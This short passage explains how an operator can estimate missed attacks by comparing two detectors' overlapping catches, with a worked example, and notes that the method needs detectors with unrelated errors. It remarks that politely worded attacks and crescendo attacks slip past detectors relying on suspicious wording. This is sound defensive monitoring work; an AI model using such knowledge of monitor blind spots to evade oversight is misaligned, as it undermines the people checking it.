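An operator can estimate how many attacks it misses by running two detectors on the same traffic and having staff check the alarms. Suppose the first detector finds 60 real attacks, the second finds 50, and 30 attacks appear on both lists. The second detector caught half of the attacks that the first one found. If it also catches half of all attacks, there were 100 in total. The two detectors together found 80 different attacks, so they both missed about 20.

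The estimate works only if the detectors make unrelated mistakes, so a probe and a classifier would be a better pair than two classifiers. Two detectors that both depend on suspicious wording would miss the same politely worded attacks, and the estimate would leave out most crescendos.
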